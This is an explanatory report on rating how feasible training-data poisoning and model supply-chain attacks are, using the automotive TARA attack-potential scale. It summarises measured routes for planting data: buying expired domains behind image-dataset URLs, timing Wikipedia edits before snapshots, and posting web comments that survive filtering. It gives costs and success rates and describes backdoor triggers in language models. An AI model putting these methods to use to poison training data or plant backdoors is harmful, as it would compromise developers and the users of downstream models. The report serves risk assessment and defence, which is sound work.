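# Rating the feasibility of training data poisoning and model supply-chain compromise

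## How attack feasibility is rated and where training-time attacks enter

In data poisoning, an attacker puts chosen text, images or labels into a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. In a model supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with something the developer takes from another party, such as a ready-made dataset, a partly trained model or a software library. Both attacks happen while the model is being built, often months or years before anyone uses the product. They are older than language models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

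A company that builds on a model exposed to data poisoning or supply-chain compromise has to decide how seriously to take these attacks. Security engineers already have a procedure for this, which includes a scale for rating how hard an attack would be. The scale describes attacks on finished products, so applying it to attacks on training takes some work.

### What a threat analysis and risk assessment does

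A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is a structured way to decide which attacks on a product deserve attention and money. Carmakers have a detailed version because a UN regulation requires a vehicle-level risk assessment before a new type of car can be approved. Their standard is *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), usually called ISO/SAE 21434.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out the steps. A team lists the product's assets, meaning anything in it that has value, and the damage that compromising them would cause. For each threat, it works out the attack paths, the sequences of steps an attacker could take to cause the damage. The team rates the impact of the damage on four levels from negligible to severe, and the feasibility of each path on four levels from very low to high. The two ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the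 team then avoids, reduces, shares or accepts the risk. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) uses the messages that control a car's brakes as an example. The threat is that someone forges those messages, and the damage is a collision after the car brakes fully at high speed.

Rating impact and feasibility separately is useful because neither determines the other. A collision is equally bad however the attacker caused it, and a sophisticated laboratory technique aimed at something worthless does little harm. Feasibility can also rise suddenly when somebody publishes a working method, while impact mostly stays the same unless the product changes.

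Impact and feasibility trade off in the final risk value. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) assigns risk level 3 both to moderate impact with high feasibility and to severe impact with low feasibility. A very low feasibility rating has a stronger effect. According to Breier and Hou, the standard's example matrix then limits the risk value to 2 for severe impact and 1 for major impact. Wrongly rating an attack path very low therefore more or less removes it from the assessment, however severe its impact.

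ISO/SAE define feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out the actions on an attack path. The probability of an attack also depends on whether anyone wants to carry it out. The evaluation guidance of Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, warns that an attacker's motivation can be used to estimate this probability only when the motivation is extremely high or low. So a high feasibility rating for poisoning would mean that the attack is easy, but would not show how many attackers are likely to try it.

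Most threats have several attack paths, and the easiest path normally sets the threat's rating. Methods differ on how to rate a path with many steps. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* rates the whole path by its hardest step, while Breier and Hou assign each factor the level that the complete path requires. The difference matters for poisoning because the path runs through several stages that other people control, and no single step need be hard.

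### The five factors

The most informative way to rate feasibility is to score the effort an attack needs, which security engineers call its attack potential. The method comes from ISO/IEC 18045, the counterpart of the Common Criteria guidance, and it adds up points for five factors. More points mean more effort, hence *lower* feasibility. Annex G of the automotive standard gives these example values, as Breier and Hou reproduce them:

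| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to one day: 0; up to one week: 1; up to one month: 4; up to six months: 17; more than six months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
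| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |
| **Total** | **0–13: high feasibility; 14–19: medium; 20–24: low; 25 or more: very low** |

The Common Criteria guidance spells out what the levels mean.

*Elapsed time* runs from the first search for a weakness, through the development of a method, to the attack itself.

*Specialist expertise* is general skill with this kind of product. A layman has none in particular. A proficient person is familiar with how such products behave from a security point of view, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. A group of five proficient people is still rated proficient. "Multiple experts" applies only where different steps need expert skill in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

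*Knowledge of the item* is information about this particular product. Public information is on the internet, and restricted information goes to partner companies under a non-disclosure agreement. Confidential information stays within particular teams at the developer. Only a few individuals hold strictly confidential information. (The older method labels the top two levels "sensitive" and "critical", with the same points.)

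*Window of opportunity* measures how much access to the product the attacker needs, and for how long. Access is "unlimited" if the attacker runs no risk of detection and can get as many samples of the product as the attack needs. "Easy" means less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples, and "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples. An attack that needs a month or more, or a hundred samples or more, is "difficult". The older method also has a level that Annex G's example scale lacks, "none", for cases where the opportunity is shorter than the attack. For example, an attack that takes two weeks can't succeed if the owner changes the key every week.

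*Equipment* is standard if the attacker already has it or can easily download it. Specialised equipment requires a purchase or some programming. The guidance's example is using hundreds of PCs linked over the internet, which is probably its closest equivalent to renting computing power for a trial training run. Bespoke equipment is purpose-built, very expensive or subject to distribution controls. If separate steps of an attack need different bespoke equipment, the top level applies.

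Voltage glitching, which disturbs a chip's power supply for an instant so that it skips a security check, shows how the points add up. Breier and Hou rate the first successful attack on a given chip as needing up to a month (4 points), expert skill (6), public knowledge (0) and specialised equipment (4). Unlimited access to the chip adds nothing, so the total is 14, or medium feasibility. Someone who follows the published recipe needs a week and proficient skill, which lowers the total to 8 and raises the feasibility to high. If that person has to get at a stranger's car unnoticed, the limited window of opportunity adds 10 points and the rating returns to medium. Another attack in the same comparison, which uses electromagnetic pulses to disturb the check on a software update, receives all four ratings depending on who carries it out and when.

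The same chip gets different ratings depending on the assumed attacker, and for training-time attacks analysts have wide latitude in choosing that attacker. They also disagree about how to score the window of opportunity, as the section on expert ratings describes.

Three features of the scale matter when applying it to poisoning. The first is that the score for elapsed time jumps from 4 points to 17 once an attack takes more than a month. The older method rises in smaller steps and gives two months 7 points. If a proficient attacker needs two months and nothing else, the total is 10 on the older values, which means high feasibility, but 20 on Annex G's, which means low. An attack that mostly consists of waiting could easily pass the one-month mark and have its feasibility rated too low.

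The factors can also substitute for one another. Better equipment or more skill may save time, and the evaluator is supposed to consider the least demanding combination. The guidance describes its point values as "not mathematically proven," and evaluators are expected to adjust them to the technology.

The third feature is that the basic model leaves out reliance on "unlikely chance occurrences", though an evaluator may cite it to justify a different rating. Someone who plants a page on the web usually cannot know whether a given model will ever learn from it. This uncertainty is much of what makes poisoning hard, and none of the five factors covers it.

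The standard also lets teams rate feasibility using the exploitability metrics of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), or using the attack vector alone, meaning how close the attacker has to get to the product.

### From a web page to a product

Language models are trained on text, much of it from the public web. A program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves copies of what it finds. Developers or dataset publishers then filter out duplicates and junk, and add other sources such as code. Some publishers release only a list of web addresses, so anyone who wants the dataset has to download the contents themselves. NIST points out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the content they serve.

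The filtered dataset then goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, describes an openly released family of models whose pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of more specialised data, and a third, which accustomed the model to long documents, used 50 or 100 billion depending on the model's size. A document in the midtraining data makes up about 59 times as large a share of its stage as it would in pretraining. The Olmo developers also sampled high-quality text more heavily, so a document that scores well can have more influence on the model than one that only passes the filter.

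Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In the typical sequence NIST describes, people write example answers for the model to imitate, other people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses those comparisons to reward the model for better answers. The datasets are small and high-quality, but by design they may come from many human contributors, which gives people outside the company a chance to tamper with the data late in training.

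At any point the developer can save the model's parameters to a file, called a checkpoint, and publish it. Open developers now do this routinely. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints from every major stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The checkpoints from each stage of *Apertus 1.5* (2026) are available on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, along with all the training data. Other companies can download a checkpoint, train the model further on their own material, connect it to their databases and tools, and sell the result. The last company in this chain may have no contact with the original developer.

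The table below shows where three kinds of attacker can interfere. An outsider has only the channels open to the public. A supplier provides something the developer uses, and this column also covers anyone who has broken into a supplier. An insider works for the developer or has the same access as someone who does.

| Stage | Outsider | Supplier | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Publishes a page, edits a public site or buys a lapsed domain | Alters pages on a site it runs or hosts | No advantage over an outsider |
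| Crawl | Changes what an address serves before the crawler arrives | Alters the stored copies | Chooses the sources or alters the copies |
| Filtered dataset | Can only write text likely to pass the filters | Adds or changes documents before release | Changes the filters or the documents |
| Pretraining | No direct access | Tampers with training software or rented computers | Changes data, code or parameters |
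| Post-training | Contributes examples or ratings where the developer invites them | Delivers poisoned examples or ratings | Changes examples or rewards |
| Checkpoint | Uploads a tampered model for others to find | Tampers with a model that the developer builds on | Swaps the file |
| Product | Enters inputs as a user | Tampers with a plug-in or library | Changes which model customers receive |

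Outsiders can mostly act at the stages near the top of the table, and whatever they plant there has to survive all the stages below. Insiders can act at almost any stage, but they first need the job or a stolen login. In the checkpoint row, there is little distinction between outsiders and suppliers, because anyone with an account can upload a model to a public platform and becomes a supplier when a developer downloads it.

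Attackers also have to find out more about some models than others before they can attack. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) compares what developers disclose about pretraining across 41 model releases. For 27 of these, developers published the parameters without the full training recipe. Of those 27, 23 documented the size of the training data, five documented how it was acquired, and one met the criterion for disclosing public datasets. The other 14 releases were fully open, and all of them disclosed enough for others to replicate the data, so the knowledge factor scores 0 for an attack on a fully open model. For most of the 27, an outsider has to guess the sources, although this may be easy if the attacker targets sites that nearly everybody crawls.

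### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts data poisoning by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model perform worse in general. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on specific inputs the attacker has chosen. In backdoor poisoning, the model learns to link a pattern, called the trigger, with a behaviour the attacker has chosen. The survey mostly concerns image classifiers, where the trigger might be a small patch in a picture and the behaviour a wrong label. For a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the behaviour might be writing insecure code or answering a request it would otherwise refuse.

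A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present, so it is hard to find by ordinary testing. Cinà and colleagues describe a customer who outsources all training to an untrusted firm and then checks the finished model's accuracy on the customer's own data. A backdoored model can pass that check because those data do not contain the trigger.

The trigger also means that the attacker needs access twice. According to NIST, backdoor attacks on predictive models are the only kind in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished system. Access to the inputs is trivial for a public chatbot, since anyone can type into it. It may be the harder half of the attack when the model is deep inside a company's own systems, unless ordinary users will write the trigger anyway. A rating of the window of opportunity has to cover both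 points of access.

Data poisoning is one way to install a backdoor. Another is model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters, as the publisher of a checkpoint does. Model poisoning can enter through the model supply chain, made up of the datasets, checkpoints, software and services from other parties that go into a finished model. NIST notes that AI inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software supply chains and adds new dependencies, including data collection and the reuse of other developers' models.

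### An attack on something that does not exist yet

The five factors assume that the attacker has access to a finished product. The automotive standard defines an "item" as components that implement a function in a vehicle, and it covers only series-production vehicles, not prototypes. ISO/SAE do ask companies to manage risk throughout development and along the supply chain. But the example scale for the window of opportunity comes from a method that counts samples of the product and days of access to it, and an outsider has no samples of a model in training and no access to it.

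Common Criteria evaluators handle tampering before delivery largely by inspecting the developer's site and procedures rather than by rating attacks. A sample checklist in the guidance includes whether the fence around the premises is high enough. Such inspections suit a smart-card factory but are much less useful for a model trained on millions of web pages that belong to strangers. Breier and Hou exclude malicious changes during manufacture from their rating method for hardware attacks, on the grounds that the attacker's opportunity and the sources of evidence are different.

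The scale does not clearly cover poisoning and supply-chain compromise. An attacker may edit a page today, wait a year for someone to train on it, and never touch the model until it is on sale. The scale does not define what counts as access in that case, or when the window of opportunity opens and closes.

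## Measured access to training data through expired domains and Wikipedia

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training data, and studies the effect on the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider can get chosen material into a dataset that people actually train on. They measured two methods. In *split-view poisoning*, the attacker changes the content at a web address listed in a dataset, after the publisher has compiled the list and before others download the content. In *frontrunning poisoning*, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer soon undoes it.

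The study measured access to training data without altering any public dataset or editing Wikipedia. The researchers assumed an attacker with little skill and a small budget, who knows only what dataset publishers have made public and can't add addresses to a dataset or rewrite its captions. An attack by such a person scores few points for expertise, knowledge or equipment, so most of its difficulty has to come from time and access.

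### Datasets that are lists of addresses

A model that connects pictures with words may learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images. The LAION-5B dataset has about five billion, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Storing the pictures is expensive, other people own the copyright, and some of the pictures raise privacy concerns, so LAION-5B's publisher, like some others, releases only an index. Each row of the index holds a picture's web address and caption.

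The index stays fixed after publication, but domain names are leased. Once an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name, and a program that downloads the dataset will pair the old caption with whatever picture the new owner serves. Every download during the attacker's lease gets the new picture, so the attacker doesn't have to guess when people will download the dataset.

The researchers looked up every domain name in ten datasets to find out how much of this space was for sale. They ran the lookups from two data centres in different regions, in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar offered it, but left out names that squatters were holding for resale, because buying those is often slow and expensive. Then they ranked the buyable domains by how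 many images each supplied per dollar and worked down the list until the budget ran out.

The table gives the results, with the buyable shares also converted into numbers of images. The last three columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 | 7 |
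| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 | no figure |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 | 3 |
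| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |

At Google Domains' July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, about 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively, for $60 a year. The researchers used 0.01% as their benchmark because earlier attacks on image models had often needed no more than that. For $1,000, the attacker could control about five times as large a share of LAION-400M and ten times as large a share of COYO-700M. Returns diminish because the attacker first buys the domains that provide the most images per dollar.

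Older datasets are the most exposed by share of images, because more of their domains have expired. The order roughly reverses by number of images, since $1,000 worth of expired domains gives control of about 190 images in PubFig and 230,000 in LAION-2B-en. Which measure matters depends on whether an attack needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. Later experiments on language models address this question.

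New datasets were also exposed. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, during the study, $1,000 would already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The publisher had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, long enough for some of the earliest domains to lapse.

### Who was still downloading

Someone who buys an expired domain can't change the copies of its images that people have already saved, so the attack only matters if people keep downloading. For each dataset, the researchers bought the three available domains that had hosted the most images and three more at random. From August 2022 they logged every request to these domains, about 15 million a month. Their server answered each image request with a "not found" error, so the study didn't add images to anyone's dataset or remove them.

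Many of those requests came from ordinary web crawlers, which the researchers filtered out. They counted a download only when a single internet address fetched at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of that visitor's requests to the domains also had to be for images in the dataset. This rule misses anyone who spread a download over several machines, so the true number is probably higher. The indexes list image addresses in random order, and most of the counted visitors requested them in exactly that order, which supports the count.

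Over six months, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The billion-image datasets had relatively few complete downloads because people mostly use smaller selections from them. About 77% of the traffic carried the signature of img2dataset, a free program. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, it can download and package 100 million images in 20 hours on a single machine, which helps explain why people download the images anew.

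It isn't possible to tell from the logs who was downloading or whether they trained a model. To test whether controlling only the images could affect a model, Carlini and colleagues trained one CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of 20 targets, they replaced 1,000 images from buyable domains and left the captions unchanged. The model assigned the intended wrong label to six of ten chosen images, and a safety filter built on CLIP wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. Each target required changing 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each group of ten targets would have cost at most $1,000.

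An attacker who controlled only the pictures could change this model. But this result comes from a single training run on a copy of the data that the researchers had altered themselves. It isn't evidence that any of the people behind those 800 downloads would have ended up with a changed model, or that the same attack would work on language models trained on text.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none. In CC-3M, only one domain with more than ten images had both changed hands and begun serving visibly different pictures, and it belonged to a squatter showing advertisements. LAION-400M was harder to check because about 175 million of its images had changed within five months of release, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved. They saw nothing malicious, but they could easily have missed a small, careful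 attack among so many innocent changes.

### Wikipedia's predictable snapshots

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) describes Wikipedia as part of virtually all pretraining mixtures, often with extra weight. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site, so developers usually use the complete snapshots, or dumps, that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes.

Vandalism on Wikipedia seldom lasts long, so a malicious edit made at a random time would usually be reverted before the next snapshot. But a published snapshot never changes, so an edit that lasts until the snapshot process copies its page stays in that snapshot even if it is reverted later. The attack therefore depends on how well an outsider can predict when the page will be copied.

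In 2022, snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia published the start time, and the pace hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. An article copied five hours after the start of one snapshot would therefore probably be copied about five hours after the start of the next.

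The snapshots don't record when the process copied each article, so Carlini and colleagues worked it out from the edit histories. The process copied each article sometime between the last edit included in the snapshot and the first edit left out. Those two edits could be days apart, but each program worked through its block in order, so the time ranges for neighbouring articles narrowed the possibilities further. The researchers then fitted a straight line through the ranges to estimate each article's copy time. The largest possible error in the estimate averaged 27 minutes.

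The 27-minute error applies only to reconstructing the times of the previous snapshot. Projecting those times forward to the next snapshot added an error of usually up to about 30 minutes, partly because the process was gradually speeding up. Combining both errors, the researchers concluded that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy.

### How many edits would survive

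The estimate also depends on how quickly editors undo bad edits. The researchers identified reversions among the edits from January 2021 to June 2022 by the wording of editors' comments. About half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, but roughly 32% took more than an hour. To be cautious, the researchers assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, which makes editors look faster than they are.

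On those figures, nearly a third of malicious edits might seem likely to last until the snapshot. The final estimate is much lower, 6.5%, because the calculation assumes the worst at both ends of the uncertainty about the copy time. For each article it multiplies two terms:

*share of edits captured = average over all articles of (1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copy time, otherwise 0) × (probability that nobody has reverted it by the latest possible copy time)*

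Editing earlier makes the attacker less likely to miss the snapshot, but gives volunteers longer to notice the edit. The researchers tried a range of offsets from the predicted snapshot time and reported the best result.

The 6.5% figure is the share of English Wikipedia articles whose snapshot copy would contain a malicious edit if someone made one well-timed edit to every article. Rate limits and bans on accounts or addresses would stop anyone long before that, as the researchers acknowledge. For rating feasibility, the figure is more useful as a chance of about 1 in 15 that a given well-timed edit is captured. Someone who made one such edit to each of 100 articles could expect six or seven to be captured. The captured text would still have to get through the developer's filters, so this chance is one component of the *inclusion probability*, the chance that planted text ends up in a finished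 training set.

The estimate has errors in both directions. The researchers chose the best offset with hindsight, which slightly overstates the attacker's success. Allowing only one attempt per article understates it, because a persistent attacker could try again after a reversion. The timing data also come only from reverted edits, so they leave out plausible falsehoods that no volunteer notices, which will be in the next snapshot whenever the attacker adds them.

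The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than English. The estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They attribute the exposure of smaller editions mainly to timing, though they also mention having fewer volunteers as a risk. A small edition takes less time to copy, so an attacker can predict more accurately when the process will reach a page. It also changes less between snapshots, which keeps the pace of copying steadier. Some very small editions got low estimates, probably as an artefact of the method. Where edits are rare, the possible copy times cover a wide range, and the worst-case assumptions then rule out most attempts. The exposure matters more outside English because multilingual datasets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

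The team trained no model for this half of the study, so the evidence shows only whether poisoned text could enter the snapshot, not how it would affect a model. They argue that the attack is practical because 6.5% is far more than earlier poisoning attacks needed. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since nobody could edit enough pages to reach 6.5%. A better argument would be that an attacker may need the snapshot to capture only a few poisoned pages, but that depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to affect a language model.

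### Defences and what they cost

The well-known remedy for split-view poisoning is to check each downloaded picture against a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes whenever the file does. The publisher adds the hash of each original picture to the index, and the downloading program discards any picture that doesn't match. This stops the attack for anyone who runs the check, provided the publisher computed the hashes before the attacker took over the domain.

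Checking hashes rejects many harmless images because websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode them. Carlini and colleagues tested the check on CC-3M, for which they still had the originals. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would discard the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would save more of them, but attackers can craft a different image that passes. The publisher could instead host the images, but that brings back the problems of storage, privacy and copyright.

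When the study began, only FaceScrub and PubFig came with cryptographic hashes of their images. Few users benefited, because the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset could check the hashes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, the publishers of CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three large LAION collections from 2022 added hashes. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset that verifies hashes, but they concede that many people would rather skip the check and have the larger dataset.

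The conference reviewers who accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new kind of weakness. The researchers replied that this protection had been missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, and from three more released after the paper first appeared. The reply is more relevant to a feasibility rating, which should reflect the controls a developer actually uses. The same attack is far harder against a developer who checks hashes.

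Frontrunning has no equally complete remedy, because a hash can't distinguish a malicious edit from a good one. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to lengthen the time an edit has to survive. In one, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order over a fixed period, so that nobody could predict when a given page would be copied. With an average reversion time of 2.5 hours and a snapshot lasting 24 hours, they calculate that this would protect about 89.5% of articles, assuming the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

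The other proposal is to delay the snapshot's release and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Increasing the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism reverted from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. The corrections must come from trusted people because attackers could otherwise use the delay to delete good material. Neither measure helps against a subtle edit that looks correct to human readers. The researchers told Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and Wikimedia's staff acknowledged it.

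### Where things stand in 2026

Researchers still build image datasets by downloading from lists of web addresses. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, used img2dataset to collect images from DataComp, a successor to the LAION datasets. By early April 2026 they had tried 372 million addresses and fetched images from 76.1% of them. Another 2.9%, or nearly 11 million, failed because the domain name was unknown. An attacker couldn't necessarily buy all of these names, since some may belong to defunct parts of live websites, and nobody checked which were for sale. Still, the figure suggests that many addresses continue to lapse.

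CommonPool, the largest DataComp collection, has 12.8 billion entries, and its index includes an image hash. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets from Hugging Face in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, although downloading an index takes much less work than downloading the images. The three large LAION collections in the table belonged to LAION-5B, which its publisher withdrew in December 2023 after an investigator found child sexual abuse material in it. The publisher released a version without the links to that material in August 2024.

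Copyright and bandwidth still discourage publishers from hosting images, and *Theia* (2026) cites both as the reasons the dataset Incidents1M is distributed only as a list of image URLs. The images in *Public Domain 12M* (2024) are in the public domain, so its publishers can archive them centrally. They do so partly because other people can change what a web link leads to.

Wikipedia's snapshots have changed more. Wikimedia decided in January 2026 to drop the mid-month run, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. That leaves an attacker one scheduled opportunity a month. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now directs users to a new export and marks the older text snapshots as deprecated. One widely used older file, containing articles without their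 full edit histories, will continue.

The new export draws on a central table of page content, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* explains. Wikimedia fills that table from a stream of edit events and then corrects it against other records. The 2022 timing model relied on programs copying articles one after another at a steady pace, so it may not apply to the new export. Wikimedia's stated aim was a more reliable service, and the change doesn't necessarily make the attack harder. If the export captures every page as it stood at one known moment, timing an edit could even become simpler, though nobody seems to have measured this. The new files come with hashes, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* records, but these only reveal tampering after the export, because an earlier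 edit is already part of the file.

In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the staff engineer xcollazo (2026) queried Wikimedia's edit history up to March 2026 and found that editors had undone 55% of all reverted edits within 48 hours. For 35%, the reversion came in a later calendar month than the edit, so the edit was probably still in place when a monthly snapshot began at the turn of the month. The count covers every Wikimedia site and all kinds of reverted edits, including routine changes on small dictionary sites where nearly all reversions come late. It therefore can't replace the 2022 figures for vandalism on the English Wikipedia, but it does show that reverted edits aren't always short-lived.

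Some developers don't depend on the public snapshots. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers bulk copies on a schedule the customer controls and a live feed of every change. An outsider would struggle to predict when those copies are made. A developer who follows the live feed would receive the malicious edit, but also its reversal.

Governments now treat both attacks as realistic. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency published *AI Data Security* jointly with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance calls both attacks "reasonably straightforward" and recommends the defences that Carlini and colleagues had proposed, along with periodic checks of listed pages by the publisher. It also repeats their figures of $60, $1,000 and 6.5%, but makes stronger claims than the study did. It states that these sums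 can buy enough control for effective poisoning, though the prices are for control of images. It adds that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, though that figure does not account for the limits on mass editing.

Official guidance was still using these prices two years later, which suggests that nobody had produced better ones. The evidence for text is especially limited. Carlini and colleagues added three datasets from 2023 to their results, RefinedWeb (the web corpus used to train the Falcon language models) and two collections that mix text with images. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of the data in each came from expired domains, and $1,000 would have bought domains supplying 0.01% to 0.02%. There appears to be no newer measurement of buyable domains in a text corpus.

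Much of the text used to train language models comes from general web crawls such as Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that many developers use. Common Crawl stores the pages it visits, so buying an expired domain can't alter a page already in the archive, but it can change what the next crawl collects. Hashes don't help because there is no trusted original to compare the new page with. The NSA suggests relying on material that appears on many separate sites, and advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled datasets not to use them for now. An attacker may not need to own a domain, since many sites let strangers write on their pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines how much of that text reaches a training set.

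## How much planted web text survives crawling and filtering

A public comment box lets an outsider get text into a crawl without buying a domain or timing a Wikipedia edit. But developers discard most of the pages that crawlers collect, and a planted comment is lost with its page. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues used a method they call HalfLife to estimate how often such a comment would reach a finished training set.

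HalfLife splits the inclusion probability into three parts and multiplies them:

*inclusion probability = (chance that a page takes comments) × (chance that text extraction keeps the comment) × (chance that the page then passes the filters)*

### Working out the estimate

For the first part, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them.

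For the second, they used stored copies of pages to avoid harming real websites, and replaced the existing comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then ran Resiliparse, which converts a page's code into plain text and drops menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

The third part used the filters from Dolma 3, the dataset behind the Olmo 3 models. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the English-language filters, and 47.1% of the pages that passed also scored high enough on a quality classifier. Overall, 5.5% of the pages passed all the filters.

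The inclusion probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. In experiments described in the next section, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor. An attacker who picked crawled pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to get 250 into the dataset.

Few attackers would do it that way, since 97% of those pages have no comments. An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need to place about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues don't give this second figure, which is 250 divided by the product of the last two parts (0.719 × 0.055). It is more useful for rating feasibility because it measures the work the attacker would do.

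Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is shaky because 0.13% is a share of raw crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of a filtered dataset. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would also have to comment on every page that has a comment section.

### Getting the comment onto the page

The 3.4% figure covers all pages with comments, some of which may not let a stranger post. In a separate count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with a comment platform (23%) accepted posts without an account. If the same share holds for the pages in the main estimate, an attacker who won't register accounts would have to try about 820,000 random pages, instead of 190,000, to place the same 6,300 comments.

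WordPress, the publishing software, runs on 85% of the pages with comments. The researchers installed it on their own machines with default settings, and all three automated posting methods they tried succeeded. These methods may succeed less often on real sites. According to WordPress' *Comment moderation*, the software tests each new comment and holds any that fail in a queue until the site's owner approves them. Crawlers can't collect comments while they are in the queue. Owners can also hold every comment for approval, or have the software delete comments containing listed words.

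Many sites also try to block automated visitors. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports soft blocks on 7% to 15% of 10,000 websites visited with automated browsers, mostly because of bot detection. Blocking at that rate would hardly matter, since an attacker who needed 6,300 published comments would have to submit at most about 7,400. But that study only tested loading pages, and someone posting thousands of comments would presumably meet more resistance. If moderators and spam filters stopped nine comments in ten, the attacker would have to submit about 63,000. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect protection on a site's server, and nobody seems to have measured how many such comments real sites would publish.

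HalfLife also doesn't account for time. It starts from pages that Common Crawl has already collected, but a real comment must still be there when the crawler next visits. Even if it is, a later crawl may undo the attack. Dolma 3 combined 104 crawls and, according to *Olmo 3*, kept only the most recent copy from each group of near-identical pages. If the site's owner deleted the comment and a later crawl collected the clean page, the clean copy would probably replace the poisoned one. The HalfLife researchers included a deduplication step, which made no difference to survival, but their sample came from a single crawl and so couldn't reproduce this effect.

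### The page matters more than the comment

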